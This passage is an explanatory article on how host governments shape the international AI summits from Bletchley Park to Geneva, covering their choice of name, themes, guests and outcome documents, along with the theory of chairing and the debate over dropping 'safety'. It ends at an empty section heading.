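# What host countries decide at AI summits: name, themes, guests and outcome documents

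## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

The AI summits are international meetings where political leaders, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss the capabilities and risks of artificial intelligence and how governments should respond. The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, Switzerland will host in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028.

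No treaty established the AI summits and no organisation runs them, so the host government decides many of the things that fixed rules would otherwise settle: the event's name, themes, guest list and type of outcome document. How freely the host can decide, and when it needs others to agree, differs for each of these.

### The meetings in order

| Date | Host | Official name | Governments taking part |
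|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | AI Seoul Summit | 28 countries and the EU |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France | AI Action Summit | About 90 countries invited |
| 16–20 February 2026 | India | India AI Impact Summit | 88 countries and the EU endorsed the declaration |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit | Not yet known |
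| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | – | – |

The first summit was small and closed. The British government wanted to discuss "frontier AI", its term that year for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) described a gathering of "a small number of countries", along with academics, companies and civil society representatives who had already worked on the subject. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) reports that ministers from all the invited governments met on the first day and a smaller group of leaders met on the second. This University of Oxford policy memo drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, so its account of procedure is partly first-hand.

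South Korea and the UK organised the Seoul summit together six months later. It repeated the Bletchley format, with the same governments, a day for ministers and a video meeting for the same small group of leaders.

France broadened the summit format. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a preview by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists two official days, two "Science Days", a "Cultural Weekend" and dozens of side events across the week. The nearly 1,000 guests ranged from heads of state and chief executives to think-tank directors and artists.

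India then opened the summit to the public. The New Delhi event combined a conference with a technology fair, and held closed sessions for heads of state and company chiefs late in the week. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the event. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by analysts who had attended, put the number at 300,000 and described the summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Sources differ slightly on the dates. The events listing in Digital Watch's *2027 Geneva AI Summit* gives 16–20 February, while Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a reference page on the series, gives only 19–20 February, which seems to refer to the high-level sessions.

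The figures in the last column of the table measure different things. The Bletchley figure is close to a true attendance count. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of confirmed attendees, includes 27 foreign governments and the European Commission, which makes 28 countries and the EU once the host is added. Velasco and colleagues give the same total for the governments that signed the summit's declaration, but with Chile in place of New Zealand. The Paris figure counts invitations, and the Delhi figure counts endorsements. Abraham lists 88 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as endorsers of the Delhi text, and Brookings gives a slightly higher total. Endorsements can fall well short of invitations, as in Paris, where Abraham reports that 61 countries endorsed the joint declaration. The figures therefore can't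 show whether Delhi drew more governments than Paris, but they do suggest that fewer than 30 countries attended each of the first two summits and that roughly three times as many were involved in the next two.

Switzerland's plans took shape slowly. At the Paris summit, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, expressed interest in hosting. In June 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, declared its intention to host in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2025). President Guy Parmelin made the announcement in New Delhi the following February. He also spoke of working with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. Rösti gave the dates on 6 July 2026, during a UN meeting in Geneva, according to the Swiss news report *Sommet mondial de l'IA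 à Genève* (La Télé, 2026). In August the government confirmed them in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026), with the Palexpo exhibition centre as the venue. The plan had not changed by late November, when Andrey (2026), a Swiss member of parliament, used the column *Parldigi direkt* to call for results from the June summit in Geneva.

### What the series does not have

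Velasco and colleagues point out that the AI summits began before there was an institution to run them. Governments that want to meet regularly on a subject usually found an organisation first. They agree on a charter, which sets out the body's purpose, members and procedures, and fund a secretariat, the permanent staff who convene the meetings and stay on when the chair changes. The UN climate talks work this way, with an annual conference organised by a secretariat that was created by a treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. If the AI summits ever gain an institution, it will have to grow out of the meetings.

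The AI summits have so far had no charter to set their purpose or how often they take place. The gaps between them have been about six months, nine months and a year, and the gap before Geneva will be sixteen months, although the summits are often described as annual. There is no membership list, so a government that attends one summit has no claim to a seat at the next. There is also no voting rule. A majority cannot commit a minority, and a text represents only the governments that endorse it.

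Because the summits have no secretariat, each host has to assemble its own team. In Switzerland, the environment, transport, energy and communications ministry leads the preparations, with help from the foreign and economics ministries. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, coordinates the work as the government's delegate. The cabinet settled these arrangements and the summit's strategic direction at one meeting on 12 August 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. When the Swiss team disbands, the next host has to form a new one, using any advice that earlier hosts choose to share.

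Even the choice of host has no fixed procedure. When the Swiss cabinet declared its interest in June 2025, officials told the regulatory news service MLex that they were in touch with their Indian counterparts about how to announce it officially (*Switzerland expresses interest in hosting 2027 global AI summit*, 2025).

In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues proposed changing much of this. A core group of leading AI countries would choose hosts from competing bids two years ahead, a small staff would stay on from one summit to the next, and the previous, current and next hosts would coordinate as a troika. Eighteen months later, in an update also titled *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat. They again called for a more durable secretariat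 and coordinated agendas. As advocates of more structure, they have a reason to emphasize its absence, but the Swiss preparations fit their description well enough.

Comparing the summits with older institutions requires two more terms. A standing forum is a body with a settled membership that continues to exist between meetings. Some standing forums are based on treaties, including the EU Council, where ministers of the member states meet. Others, such as the G7 group of rich democracies and the larger G20, are informal and have no permanent secretariat of their own.

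Many standing forums have a rotating presidency, which one member holds for a fixed term and then passes on. An AI summit instead has a host, the government that convenes the meeting on its territory and usually pays for it and chairs it. In both cases sherpas, the officials who represent leaders in the preparations, negotiate the texts beforehand. Unlike a G20 president, who takes over a membership that somebody else settled, the host of an AI summit can decide how much to keep of the reputation and unfinished business it inherits from earlier summits.

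### Four powers and one test

The host of an AI summit makes four kinds of decisions that matter politically. It names the event, sets the themes, invites the guests, and chooses what sort of outcome document to aim for, which it then drafts. Hosts often set the themes by dividing the summit and its preparation into tracks, which are parallel themes or working groups.

One way to test whether a host can exercise each of these powers alone, or needs someone's consent, is to ask whether its decision would stand if every other government objected. The host can choose the name of the next summit alone. "We have decided," a Swiss foreign ministry official said of the title Geneva AI Summit, in ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026), and no other government had to ratify it. The host has only partial control over the guest list, because it can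 send or withhold invitations but cannot make anyone come.

Others can influence a host's decisions even when the host does not need their consent. Switzerland is planning a series of events before the summit, called the Road to Geneva, with consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. Those who take part may well change the government's mind, but they have no veto. A host may also decide against something because it fears that important guests would stay away, but the decision is still the host's.

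Hosts may also need the consent of parties other than foreign governments. At a summit with two organisers, as in Seoul, each needs the other's consent. Sponsors could in principle gain a say by helping to pay for a summit, but the Swiss Federal Council has ruled this out for Geneva, announcing that financial contributions will not influence the summit's direction, agenda or political outcomes.

Outcome documents show the clearest split between what the host can decide alone and what needs others' consent. The term covers any text a summit produces, whoever endorses it. A joint declaration is a political text that governments sign, and it is not legally binding. The host can write the first draft and decide when to stop negotiating, but each other government decides whether to sign. One summit can produce several such texts, backed by different groups. At Bletchley Park, the whole group of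 governments signed the declaration on the first day, and a smaller group of leaders agreed a further statement on safety testing on the second. Companies can also sign documents, as AI developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia did in Seoul, and those documents need the companies' consent.

A chair's statement is a summary that the chair can issue without anyone else's signature, recording what participants discussed and where the chair thinks they agreed. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, ended with a text of this kind. Delegations from 163 countries attended, and the two co-chairs afterwards published an account of the main discussions and of "emerging areas of convergence", as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports. Getting all 163 delegations to approve every line would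 have taken much longer, but without that approval, a government that dislikes the summary can correctly say that it never agreed to it.

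## Why the host decides, and what restrains it without written rules

The host government of an AI summit gets most of its power by default, because the summits have no charter, secretariat or rules of procedure to assign decisions to anyone else.

### How decisions reach the host

Some of the host's power comes from choosing the city and the venue and controlling the border that foreign guests have to cross. Invited guests can't attend if they can't get a visa or afford a hotel. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* raises this problem about Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities, and calls for "meaningful support" for participants who need it. Heads of state will get in regardless, so these barriers mainly affect civil society groups and people from poorer countries.

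The host also usually pays for the summit, so it can decide what to fund. A government that wanted a session on military AI, for example, would need the host to provide a room, staff and a slot in the programme, or would have to hold its own event elsewhere in town.

In the months before a summit, the host's sherpa talks to other governments one at a time. Each government tells the sherpa what it wants from the event and, if it trusts the host, what it could not sign. The host ends up knowing nearly every government's limits, while a guest knows only its own and perhaps those of a few allies.

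That map helps the host write the first draft of a declaration. Everyone else then has to ask for changes, which takes effort. A delegation with a dozen objections will probably press only the few its minister cares about, so much of the first draft can survive because nobody disliked it enough to fight it.

How much the host affects the result is hard to measure because summits differ in so many ways. The UN climate talks offer a useful comparison. The Copenhagen conference broke down in 2009, but governments reached agreement in Cancún a year later. *The ‘power of process’* argues that power and interests stayed largely constant between the two, and that changes in how the host government and the UN managed the negotiations explain much of the difference. Two conferences can't settle the question, and the delegates in Cancún could learn from the recent failure, but the comparison suggests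 that the host's role goes beyond logistics.

### Tallberg's theory of the chair

*The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining* (2002), by the Swedish political scientist Jonas Tallberg, gives a general account of where a chair's influence comes from. Tallberg began by noting that existing models of bargaining treated all the parties as the same kind of player, with different wishes and strengths, and so left out the role of the one who runs the meeting.

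Governments guard their authority closely, but they still let a chair run their negotiations. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argued that they do so because talks without a chair tend to fail in three ways.

Governments may never settle on an agenda unless somebody controls how they choose it. Suppose three governments must choose by majority vote whether to focus on safety, investment or access for poorer countries. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers investment, then access, then safety, and the third prefers access, then safety, then investment. Safety beats investment by two votes to one, investment beats access, and access beats safety. Every option loses to another, so the voting could continue indefinitely unless somebody sets the order of the votes, and whoever sets it can affect which option wins. AI summits do not vote, but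 coalitions can shift in much the same way when a subject involves several issues.

Negotiations may also collapse even when there is a compromise that both sides would have accepted. Governments hide what they would accept, because they can no longer trade a concession they have revealed early. A chair who has heard each side in private can see where their positions overlap and write a text that fits. Governments often go further and let the chair replace their competing proposals with a single negotiating text.

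The third problem is that a group needs someone to speak for it when it deals with outsiders. This matters less for an AI summit, which lasts a few days and rarely negotiates as a group with outsiders.

Solving these problems gives the chair private information and control of procedure. That control includes when and how often the parties meet, whether they meet all together or in small groups, whether they work from one text or several, who gets the floor, and how the chair sums up. Tallberg expects chairs to use these advantages for themselves as well as for the group, so if several texts would satisfy everybody, the chair will steer towards the one it likes best.

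He had already applied part of this argument to the EU Council, whose presidency many scholars thought carried responsibility but no power. In *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, Tallberg (2003) distinguished agenda-setting, which introduces a new issue; agenda-structuring, which gives more or less weight to issues already on the agenda; and agenda exclusion, which keeps an issue from being discussed. His examples came mainly from the six presidencies between 1999 and 2001. Examples can show that presidencies do these things, but not how large the effect usually is. Häge later tried to measure the effect from meeting records in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*.

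The host of an AI summit can easily make all three moves. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to the safety agenda it took over from Britain, as the Washington think tank CSIS describes in *The AI Seoul Summit*. French officials told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. A host can exclude a topic simply by not including it, because the series has no standing agenda.

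The theory needs some adjustment to fit these summits, though. In Tallberg's account, the decision rule limits the chair. If everyone must agree, few texts are acceptable, so the chair has less room to favour its own than it would under majority voting. AI summits use neither rule. A declaration represents only the governments that endorse it, so the host can keep a sentence that one guest rejects and accept fewer endorsements. This gives the host more freedom than a chair bound by consensus, provided it can accept the missing endorsements.

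Tallberg also argues that governments tolerate some self-interest from a rotating chair because their own turn will come. The AI summits have no set order of hosts, and most guests have no particular reason to expect a turn. By his logic, they should be less tolerant of a self-serving host than EU members are of a self-serving presidency.

The biggest difference is that Tallberg takes the parties to a negotiation as given, whereas the host of an AI summit chooses whom to invite. But the host lacks the permanent secretariat that gives chairs in standing organisations much of their knowledge of the subject and the procedure. It has to find its own experts, and Velasco and colleagues noted that the early hosts had a command of advanced AI safety that later ones might not share. A host with few specialists has the same formal freedom, but it may depend on others to tell it what a good text would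 contain.

Tallberg also set out a rival view, in which chairs follow shared ideas of proper conduct, such as impartiality, more than calculations of gain. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, give this view some support from the climate talks. They argue that negotiators let a chair mediate on substance only when they believe the chair is competent and acting in everyone's interest.

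The self-interested version better explains how hosts choose AI summit themes. Velasco and colleagues found that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities, and hosts have made little effort to hide this. Drafting is probably different, because a host that wants many signatures has a practical reason to look fair, whatever it believes about how chairs should behave.

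### The older habit of letting the host preside

Governments let hosts run meetings long before anyone had a theory of why. The British diplomat Ernest Satow observed in his manual for diplomats, *A Guide to Diplomatic Practice* (1922), that nineteenth-century congresses mostly took place in the capital of one of the powers concerned, and that the host's chancellor or foreign minister presided.

Earlier congresses had usually met on neutral ground, often with mediators in the chair, and procedure could take up a lot of time. The diplomats who negotiated the Peace of Westphalia in the 1640s split their congress between Münster and Osnabrück, mainly so that France and Sweden could each take precedence in one town and not argue over which ranked higher. Disputes about titles, first visits and the wording of delegates' credentials still held up the main business for more than fifteen months after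 the planned opening.

By 1830 a host could preside without first settling such formalities. Five powers met in London that November to deal with the Belgian revolt against the Dutch king. According to Satow, the minutes of the first sitting mention no choice of chairman, no secretaries and no procedure. Lord Aberdeen, the British foreign secretary, presided "as a matter of course".

Modern organisations kept parts of this custom but wrote limits into it. For example, under the rules of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, the inviting government still sends the invitations, a year before the conference opens. But in the version of the rules that appears in the Nepal Law Commission's *General Provisions Regarding Conferences*, it has to invite every member of the union, and the secretary-general invites the observers, so the host doesn't choose the guests.

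The custom that the host presides has lasted better. In 2018 Morocco was preparing to host a UN conference on migration, and the General Assembly had decided that the conference would elect two presidents. Morocco objected in a letter (United Nations, 2018), explaining that the provision dated from when the conference was planned for New York. It said that by long-standing practice, a representative of the host country is the sole chair of any major UN conference held away from headquarters. Morocco was arguing for its own seat, so it had reason to make the practice sound firm. But it was appealing to custom against a written resolution, which suggests that it thought the custom carried weight.

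A country that hosts a UN conference does not control how the conference is run. Under draft standard rules in a 1983 United Nations report, the UN body that convenes a conference could give it special rules or let it adopt its own. If that body did neither, the standard rules would apply automatically. The General Assembly convenes the conference, and a member state provides the venue. At an AI summit, one government does both, and if it proposes no rules, there are no standard ones to apply.

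### What guests can refuse

The London conference also shows the limits of a presiding host's power. The Dutch king had asked the five powers to deliberate, but he refused to sign the treaty they signed with Belgium in November 1831. Lord Palmerston, who had replaced Aberdeen, offered a slightly amended draft in September 1832, without success. Britain and France then blockaded the Dutch coast, and French troops took the citadel of Antwerp. The king's representatives did not accept the terms until 1839.

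The host of an AI summit cannot force other governments to accept its plans. A government that dislikes them can stay away, or attend and decline to sign the declaration, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris.

A government can also attend but send someone junior. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that a vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, led China's delegation in New Delhi. China may have had ordinary reasons for sending him, and one delegation proves little about what Beijing thought of the event, but the host had no say in whom China sent. Velasco and colleagues point out that the G20 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, have clear expectations about heads of state attending, while the AI summits get leaders from some countries and lower-level officials from others.

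The threat of these refusals probably matters most before the summit opens, when a host drops or softens a proposal that might keep presidents at home. Few people notice if a small country stays away, but if the United States or China does, the host has a much harder time claiming that its summit represents the world's leading AI powers. A few governments therefore have a good deal of influence over an agenda that the host formally controls.

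### What earlier summits leave behind

A new host also inherits promises made at earlier summits. At Bletchley Park, the participants agreed to meet again about every six months, first in South Korea and then in France, according to CSIS. They also commissioned an expert report on the science of frontier AI, and its interim version came out to mark the opening of the Seoul summit. In Seoul, companies promised to present their risk management frameworks in Paris. France could choose a new title and themes for its summit but could not cancel that commitment.

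The host could decide how much attention their work would get. The British security institute RUSI later argued, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, that Paris had replaced the caution of the earlier meetings with "boosterism". That is a critic's word, but it fits what the French officials had told CSIS about safety becoming one topic among several. An inherited promise can put an item on the programme, but the host may still give it little attention.

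### Partners who share the work

Sharing the job with another government restrains a host more directly. Seoul is the clearest case, because South Korea and Britain divided the event in public. CSIS reports that President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session, and that their technology ministries hosted the ministers' meeting. South Korea's foreign ministry ran an AI Global Forum alongside the ministers' meeting, with mostly the same participants and no British co-host.

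Some of the results look British and others Korean. The organisers kept the Bletchley practice of inviting China only to the ministerial meeting. Britain also supplied an experienced negotiator, Henry de Zoete, who had led its work on the Bletchley summit and was a co-lead sherpa for Seoul. South Korea got its two extra themes and, in the forum, an event of its own. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the new themes diluted what had made the first summit distinctive. CSIS did not report which government drafted which text or what either gave up, so these details are only a rough guide to who had more influence.

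Velasco and colleagues list benefits of joint hosting, such as shared costs and continuity, but warn that the whole event can stall if the co-hosts disagree on something important. That didn't happen at the Seoul summit, perhaps because Britain mostly wanted to continue the Bletchley format and South Korea mostly wanted to add to it.

Co-chairing can involve much less. India co-chaired the Paris summit, with Prime Minister Narendra Modi beside President Emmanuel Macron, and left as the next host. This gave India a prominent place at a summit a year before it had to run one. But France still convened the Paris summit, in its own capital and with its own officials and budget, and India's title of co-chair is not enough to establish how much it contributed to the agenda or the declaration.

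Switzerland's dealings with India were even looser. In January 2026 the Swiss cabinet confirmed that it intended to host, and said that it had prepared in close collaboration with India and that the final decision would come at the Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). In the headline of its February announcement, the cabinet said that President Parmelin had met Modi and secured Geneva as the venue. This wording suggests that the Swiss treated India's agreement as necessary, even though no rule required it. India had influence over the choice of its successor because it was the current host, and a claim to the next summit would look most official if made at the current one.

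The Swiss government has not explained in these announcements what India asked for in return, if anything. Parmelin promised to work with the United Arab Emirates but gave no detail about what the Emirates would help decide. When the cabinet settled the summit's theme and organisation in August, its announcement named only Swiss ministries and a Swiss-appointed delegate. India and the Emirates may well have influence in private, but Switzerland has made the formal decisions so far.

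### Who pays, and what a sponsor might get

Money could also restrain a host. To prevent that, Switzerland bars sponsors from influencing the direction, agenda or outcomes of the Geneva summit. In January the Swiss Federal Council announced that its existing budget covered the costs, with additional contributions from third parties.

The estimated cost of 6 million francs is small for a rich country's government, which gives the Swiss some protection from pressure by sponsors. If the budget does cover the costs, no sponsor can threaten to stop the summit by pulling out. A poorer host, or one planning a much larger event, would have less protection. The estimate is only for the main event, so the full cost may be higher once the Swiss add the consultations and meetings before the Geneva summit.

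The rule does not mention invitations, speaking slots, side events or time with ministers, which are what a company would most plausibly hope to get for its money. A sponsor could benefit from these without influencing the declaration at all. Brookings complains that technology companies supplied almost half of one year's speakers at the International Telecommunication Union's own AI summit, and calls this a case of "corporate capture". That share doesn't prove that anyone bought a place, but it shows why a rule about agendas and outcomes may not satisfy critics who worry about who gets to speak. Publishing the list of sponsors alongside the list of speakers would let outsiders check how many sponsors were given speaking slots.

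### Commitment against continuity

In their January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues treated the host's freedom as a trade-off. A leader who can shape a summit around national interests, local industry and personal priorities has a reason to put time and prestige into it. That prestige helps the host's sherpa, who can use the event's visibility to get commitments from other governments. A charter that fixed the themes in advance might make the summit more consistent, but a president might then hand it to a junior minister.

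The drawback of letting each host decide is that topics change from one summit to the next, and work that needs several years can drop off the agenda when a new government takes over as host. The quality of the agenda also depends on how much the host knows.

The evidence for the first half of this argument is thin. When the memo came out, there had been only two summits, and Britain had organised or co-organised both. The memo acknowledges that the high-level commitment might owe as much to determined heads of government as to flexible rules. De Zoete co-wrote the memo, so its description of the first two summits as successful is partly an organiser's judgement of his own work. The record supports the second half more clearly, since the summits' emphasis changed in Seoul and again in Paris.

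They proposed dividing the powers. The core group of leading AI countries that chose the hosts would also control one track, on the governance of advanced AI. A committee drawn from the group would set that track's agenda over several years. The host would choose the themes and most of the guests for a second, broader track on AI in the public interest. Hosts would keep the final say over what their summits produced.

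The proposed membership of the core group shows how hard this would be. Velasco and colleagues suggested fifteen countries and the EU, and only members could bid to host. Switzerland was not on the list. But the memo also recommended neutral venues, which rival AI powers can attend more easily, and Geneva is among the best examples. The criteria were provisional, and the group could have changed them. Still, when the host after India was chosen, a fixed membership would have raised the kind of dispute that the informal system let everyone avoid.

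Timing also makes it harder to limit the host's freedom. The current host is best placed to give up some of that freedom, but it has just acquired it and has a summit to deliver. Past hosts have less to lose but also less to offer, and future hosts may prefer to wait for their turn.

By the time Velasco and colleagues published their July 2026 update, the series had moved in one way toward what they wanted. It now had named hosts through 2028, which gives the Emirates roughly the two years' notice that the memo had recommended. The host still set the agenda. The update again proposed the two tracks, along with separate technical meetings, so that larger and more public summits would not crowd out work on frontier AI. Four weeks later, the Swiss cabinet chose the theme and priorities for Geneva on its own.

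## Choosing the summit's name

The host of an AI summit has more freedom over the name than over its other decisions, because guests who dislike the name can do little except use another. Each of the five hosts has chosen a new one. Of these changes, dropping the word "safety" after the first summit caused the most argument.

### Safety, then Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first summit on 7 June 2023, the day he met President Biden in Washington. The name was not quite settled. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* mentioned only AI in its headline but promised a summit "on AI safety" in its text. Sunak's reason was that AI could transform lives for the better if it was "developed and used in a way that is safe and secure". The government also cited a warning made a week earlier by dozens of experts that AI could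 endanger humanity as pandemics and nuclear weapons do.

The name "AI Safety Summit" closely matched the programme. The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists five objectives, all concerning safety, including the last, which was to show how developing AI safely would let people use it for good.

South Korea's presidential office announced the "AI Seoul Summit" in April 2024, as Asia Business Daily's *Korea-UK Joint 'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held from Next Month* reported. Neither organiser explained why the title no longer included "safety". British officials still described the meeting as "the latest international summit on AI safety" in the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024). The Korean science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, hoped for more cooperation on "not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion".

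Korean officials explained the summit's wider agenda but did not say it was the reason for the new name, though their remarks suggest it. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, told reporters that innovation and inclusivity came "on top of safety", according to Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*. President Yoon (2024) gave the same purpose in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*. Asia Business Daily reported that the presidential office afterwards presented the broader scope as one of the summit's achievements.

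The trade publication TechInformed asked, "Where did the 'safety' go?" and guessed that the organisers either wanted to broaden the subject or had to avoid confusion with the AI Summit, an existing event at London Tech Week. The second guess doesn't explain much, since "AI Safety Summit" would have avoided that confusion better than "AI Seoul Summit" did.

South Korea probably needed Britain to agree to the name, because the two governments were organising the summit together. Britain had put "safety" in the title of the first summit, and in April 2024 it announced a second summit without the word in its title.

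### "Action" and "impact"

In April 2024 the British government mentioned only "a further planned summit in France". The event had a name by 21 May, when the UK government published the Seoul Declaration. In the declaration, the EU and ten countries, including France, looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit" but did not explain the name.

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for AI, explained the change of name in July on a podcast from the Washington AI Network (2024). The presenter asked whether France had made the change because it wanted poorer countries to feel that AI was for them too. Bouverot gave one reason for dropping "safety" and another for choosing "action". Safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", she said, which stops people from being "on the front foot". The French chose "action" because two summits had already taken place and they wanted to show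 that "you're not just meeting to meet". Earlier in the interview, she had argued that governments should stop adding voluntary commitments and do something concrete, such as helping countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia get computing power, data and training.

"Action" could mean several things. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), Bouverot told French members of parliament the following February that the aim had been to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She also described an economic goal, which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) linked the "summit for action" to France's belief in progress and celebrated 109 billion euros of investment, but he didn't explain the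 name. In CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" meant AI adoption. Such a broad title is useful to a host with a thousand guests, because a government that wanted help for poorer countries and a company that wanted to build data centres could both feel that it included them.

India's official reason sounds much like the French one. IndiaAI, the government programme behind the New Delhi summit, wrote of an "urgent need to move beyond aspirational frameworks toward concrete, measurable impact". Abhishek Singh, who ran the programme, put it more briefly as "from intent to impact", according to Northeast Herald's *India's AI Impact Summit promises a game-changing future for technology and society* (2026). On a podcast from the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre in Delhi, he said the summit would look at AI's impact across sectors to understand both risks and benefits,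 so the new word, as he used it, included harm.

It is less clear when India chose the name. IndiaAI says Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the "India–AI Impact Summit 2026" in Paris in February 2025, but he may have announced only the event there, not its name. Indian officials did not explain why they replaced "action" with "impact". The French had implied that the first two summits were mostly talk, and a year after Paris, the Indians were still calling for something more concrete than frameworks. Both names let the host suggest that practical work would start with its own summit.

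### Geneva without a qualifying word

Switzerland took about a year to settle on a name. The Swiss Federal Council wrote of "a global summit on artificial intelligence" in June 2025 and used "AI Summit 2027" in January 2026. After President Guy Parmelin's announcement in New Delhi the following month, Swissinfo (2026), the public broadcaster's international service, called it the "World Summit on Artificial Intelligence". The regional investment agency GGBA used the same name in *Geneva to host 2027 World Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The national association for digitalisation, digitalswitzerland, called it the "Global AI Summit 2027" in *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*. Some Indian journalists kept the name of India's own summit, as in BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

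Katharina Frey, a senior adviser at the Swiss foreign ministry, ended the uncertainty on 23 June 2026 by giving the official name as the Geneva AI Summit. She told ThePrint that it "truly aligns with our core values of neutrality", but didn't say what the name was neutral between. She probably meant safety and innovation, since naming the summit only after its city favours neither. ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) quotes at length a July speech in which the Swiss minister Albert Rösti still used the old name, "World Summit on AI", alongside "Geneva AI Summit 2027".

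The Swiss put their message in a separate theme rather than in the name. By August the Federal Office of Communications was using "Bridging Innovation and Trust" alongside the name. This was closer to the Korean approach than to the French or Indian one, because the Seoul organisers had also combined a plain title with a slogan for the leaders' session, "Building upon the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future".

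Journalists have to use a summit's title to identify the event, but they can leave out its motto. A plain title such as the Geneva AI Summit also lets ministers attend without seeming to endorse a particular view of what matters about AI. But it gives campaigners less to hold the host to. A government looks foolish if it convenes a "safety" summit and then spends two days on investment, whereas almost any programme would fit the Geneva title.

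### Who took up the new names

Other governments readily adopted each host's title. Ten countries and the EU wrote "AI Action Summit" into the Seoul Declaration as an ordinary diplomatic courtesy, and France didn't need their signatures to use the name.

Unlike the summits, the international network of AI safety institutes has members, who had to agree on its new name. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, and they too wanted to drop "safety" from their shared title. The British led the calls for a change. In December 2025 the members settled on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025). A single host would probably not have chosen that title.

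Journalists and analysts took longer to adjust. The presenter who interviewed Bouverot opened by telling listeners that France was preparing "its own AI Safety Summit". GZERO Media (2025) called both the 2023 and 2024 meetings "safety" summits, though the second never had that title. In January 2026, *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, still counted Paris among the "Global AI Safety Summits" held since 2023.

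These slips show that a host can name its own event but not the series. Nobody has the authority to name the series, so people still use the first host's label. Hosts also describe the series in whatever way suits them. British officials described it in April 2024 as a series about AI safety. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications now calls Geneva "the fifth international summit dedicated to AI governance", which counts Bletchley Park as a governance summit even though the British didn't use that word in its title.

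### The argument over dropping "safety"

Critics said the summits were losing their original focus on safety. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international treaty to halt the most advanced AI development, complained that France had dropped "the all-important 'Safety' focus". Less radical observers made the point more mildly. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the original vision of a safety summit had "diluted over time". Neuillé (2025), in *From Safety To Action*, reported concern among AI safety researchers and agreed that safety was no longer central to the Paris programme, though it was still covered under the heading of trust.

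PauseAI also speculated that disappointed officials had arranged a November 2024 meeting of safety institutes in San Francisco because they wanted "a true Safety Summit". A simpler explanation is that governments had already agreed in Seoul that their institutes would work together, and the institutes needed to meet somewhere to do that.

Supporters of the change said that "safety" appealed mainly to countries that already had advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that many governments worried most about missing out on the technology, so a message of openness and innovation would inspire them more than one about future risks. Brookings made a similar point after the New Delhi summit, adding that many countries feared that cost, regulation or unsuitable systems would shut them out. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, defended the change most enthusiastically,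 describing the move away from "speculative long-term risks" in Paris as "a leap forward".

The larger number of governments at the later summits is only weak evidence that the new names attracted them. Britain deliberately kept its guest list short, while France and India invited far more countries. Many of those governments might also have accepted an invitation to a large AI safety summit.

The two sides mostly agree about what happened. eTrade for all celebrated the same loss of attention to long-term risk that PauseAI deplored. They disagree about the dangers of AI itself. Leaders who spend a summit on jobs and investment have wasted a rare chance if the worst dangers are close and only governments acting together can prevent them. If those dangers are remote, the leaders are finally dealing with problems that people already have.

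### A change of label or a change of substance

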